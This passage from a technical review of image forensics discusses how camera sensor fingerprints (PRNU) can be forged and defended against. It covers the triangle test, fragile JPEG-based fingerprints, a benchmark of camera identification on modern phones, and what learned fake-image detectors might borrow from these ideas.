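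*Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (Geradts, 2026) offers forensic examiners software for trying the attack and a variant of the test on their own procedures. The variant groups the suspicious picture with every pair of the owner's photographs, multiplies the three correlations within each group, and takes the highest product as its score. It then compares that score with the scores of pictures from unrelated cameras.

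In simulations with tiny sensors of 128 × 128 pixels and 10 source photographs, the forgeries reached the usual identification threshold of 60 while changing pixels by only about 0.3 grey levels (converted from the reported signal-to-noise ratio). The test separated them from innocent pictures with an AUC of 0.999.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the innocent pictures came from other cameras and the ordinary correlation test would have cleared them anyway. A court needs to distinguish a forgery from a genuine photograph taken with the owner's camera, but the simulation included no such photographs. They would score higher than unrelated pictures, because they also share the fingerprint with the owner's other pictures. Even among unrelated pictures, a fixed cut-off of three standard deviations wrongly flagged 13%. Geradts therefore recommends setting the threshold from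 comparable pictures in each investigation.

### A fingerprint that JPEG destroys

The triangle test helps only after a forgery has appeared, and the owner may have to check every photograph they have published. Quiring and Kirchner (2015), in *Fragile Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, propose withholding part of the fingerprint from forgers in advance. The owner keeps uncompressed images private and publishes only JPEGs. JPEG compression generally rounds the finest detail most coarsely, so a fingerprint estimated from JPEGs lacks much of its high-frequency part. The owner can then test a supposedly uncompressed photograph for that part alone, which is called the fragile fingerprint.

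Suppose a high-frequency coefficient has a step size of 40 and the fingerprint raises it from 6 to 7. JPEG stores 0 in both cases, and averaging thousands of zeros reveals nothing. The fingerprint changes the stored value only if the coefficient is near a rounding boundary, for example if it rises from 19.5 to 20.5. A forger with a very large collection of images can therefore still learn a little about the fingerprint.

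Quiring, Kirchner and Rieck (2019), in *On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints*, measured how closely a forger's estimate of a camera's fingerprint matches the owner's. The forger's estimate came from 4,648 Nikon D7000 JPEGs, and the owner's came from 300 other, uncompressed images. The table shows the correlation between the two estimates, using all 64 coefficients of each block or only the 28 or 15 with the highest frequencies.

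| JPEG quality | All 64 coefficients | Highest 28 | Highest 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 95 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 90 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 85 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 75 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The owner loses little identification accuracy. On 1,442 uncompressed photographs from six cameras, the highest 28 coefficients identified the source camera as well as all 64 did, and even the highest 10 identified it almost perfectly.

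Quiring and colleagues then planted the forger's estimate in 100 uncompressed pictures from another camera. The forgeries passed if the public JPEGs had a quality of 100. At quality 85, no planting strength got them past a test that used the highest 15 coefficients. Trying to reconstruct the coefficients that JPEG had rounded to zero didn't reliably recover their signs, and it made the forger's fingerprint less similar to the owner's.

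The protection depends on what the owner has already published. Among more than 1.4 million images that the researchers collected from Flickr, Instagram and other sites, the average JPEG quality was 83.5, with a standard deviation of 9.2. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the images have a quality above 90, and an owner with many such images online needs a stricter choice of coefficients. Publishing many raw files would defeat the scheme. The owner should also build the reference from pictures never published in any form, because if the forger has compressed copies of them, Quiring and colleagues give strong guarantees only for a quality of 70 or less.

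Fragile fingerprints protect only uncompressed photographs. If a forger saves the forgery as a JPEG, the missing high frequencies are no longer evidence of tampering, because genuine JPEGs lack them too. Showing the reference fingerprint to a court or a login service could also expose it, so Quiring and colleagues suggest cryptographic safeguards. Fingerprints also raise a privacy concern. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González (2022) found that a fingerprint contains substantial information about the pictures used to make it. The triangle test relies on the same leakage.

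The two defences work well together because the fragile test fails when a fingerprint is planted strongly, while the triangle test fails when it is planted weakly. A forger who has only part of the fragile fingerprint must plant it more strongly to pass the fragile test, which also strengthens the leftover noise that the triangle test detects. In an experiment with 150 public JPEGs of quality 90, when the fingerprint was strong enough for forgeries to begin passing the fragile test, the triangle test already identified more than half of the forger's source photographs.

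### Identification on recent phones

These defences matter only if the fingerprint still identifies the camera. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* notes that the complexity of modern imaging devices has led researchers to re-examine how reliable PRNU is. For their benchmark, PRNU-Bench, Croitoru and colleagues tested how well a photograph can be matched to one of 76 sensors, with only five reference pictures per sensor. They ran the same test on the Dresden collection, whose 73 cameras date from 2004 to 2009.

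| Method | PRNU-Bench, correct camera ranked first | PRNU-Bench, AUC | Dresden, correct camera ranked first | Dresden, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic denoising filter and correlation | 29.1% | 0.871 | 44.3% | 0.817 |
| Neural denoiser and correlation | 59.0% | 0.909 | 65.9% | 0.835 |
| Neural denoiser, correlation and trained comparison | 73.7% | 0.967 | 68.7% | 0.901 |

The best method on PRNU-Bench ranked the correct camera first for three photographs in four, while guessing would be right about 1.3% of the time. The fingerprint therefore clearly survives in recent devices, but the method is wrong far too often for use in court.

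The comparison between old and new cameras is inconclusive. With plain correlation, the correct camera ranked first less often on PRNU-Bench, which would fit the view that modern processing damages the fingerprint, but the AUC was higher there.

The test conditions account for some of the errors. Croitoru and colleagues shrank the photographs to at most 1400 × 1400 pixels, although many of the phones produce images of about 3000 × 4000. With the neural denoiser and plain correlation, accuracy rose from 13% at 768 × 768 pixels to 41% at 1024 × 1024 and 59% at 1400 × 1400, so it might well be higher at full size. Using more than five reference pictures would probably help too. The classic methods did no better than guessing on a GoPro, perhaps because action cameras correct strong lens distortion, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of in-camera processing.

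The smartphone stress test can't fill this gap. Without an attack, its error rate was 25% for compact cameras and 9% for phones, but the researchers used three reference pictures for each compact camera and 20 for each phone. The paper also contradicts itself about which kind of device is easier to identify.

### What learned detectors could borrow

A neural network can also use a secret reference. Croitoru and colleagues trained a network to compare a camera's fingerprint with a photograph's residual. The network takes the product of the two as input and works on cameras outside its training data. An attacker who has the network but not the fingerprint can't calculate the exact gradient. However, Croitoru and colleagues didn't test any attacks, and an attacker could estimate the fingerprint from public photographs.

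A detector of generated images has no comparable secret, because a generator leaves similar marks in all its images and anyone with access to it can produce as many images as they need. Those marks are also used as evidence that an image is fake, so a forger can evade the detector by erasing them. Erasing a camera's fingerprint does not help a forger pass off a photograph as genuine, because the camera's owner looks for the fingerprint as evidence of authenticity. Learned detectors could likewise require signs of a real camera, but the marks of a camera model are not secret, since a forger can buy the same phone and take any number of uncompressed pictures.

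Quiring and colleagues suggest that defences in adversarial machine learning could also use unequal access to good data. A news agency, for instance, could train a detector on unpublished raw files from its own photographers' cameras and require raw files for every submission. A forger who had seen only the published JPEGs would have to imitate detail that those files don't contain. This would protect marks specific to the agency's own cameras, but not marks that other cameras of the same model share.

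The triangle test is harder to adapt because it depends on the forger averaging photographs that the defender also has. A perturbation computed from a detector's gradients contains no such photographs. A network that has learned to imitate a camera's traces doesn't explicitly add up residuals either, and Geradts considers detecting this kind of learned copying the main open problem.

Learned detectors could more easily adopt the idea of pairing tests with opposite requirements for the forger, as TRIM's two checks nearly have. Such a pair would need an experiment like the one Quiring and colleagues ran for camera fingerprints, which measured both defences across a range of attack strengths.
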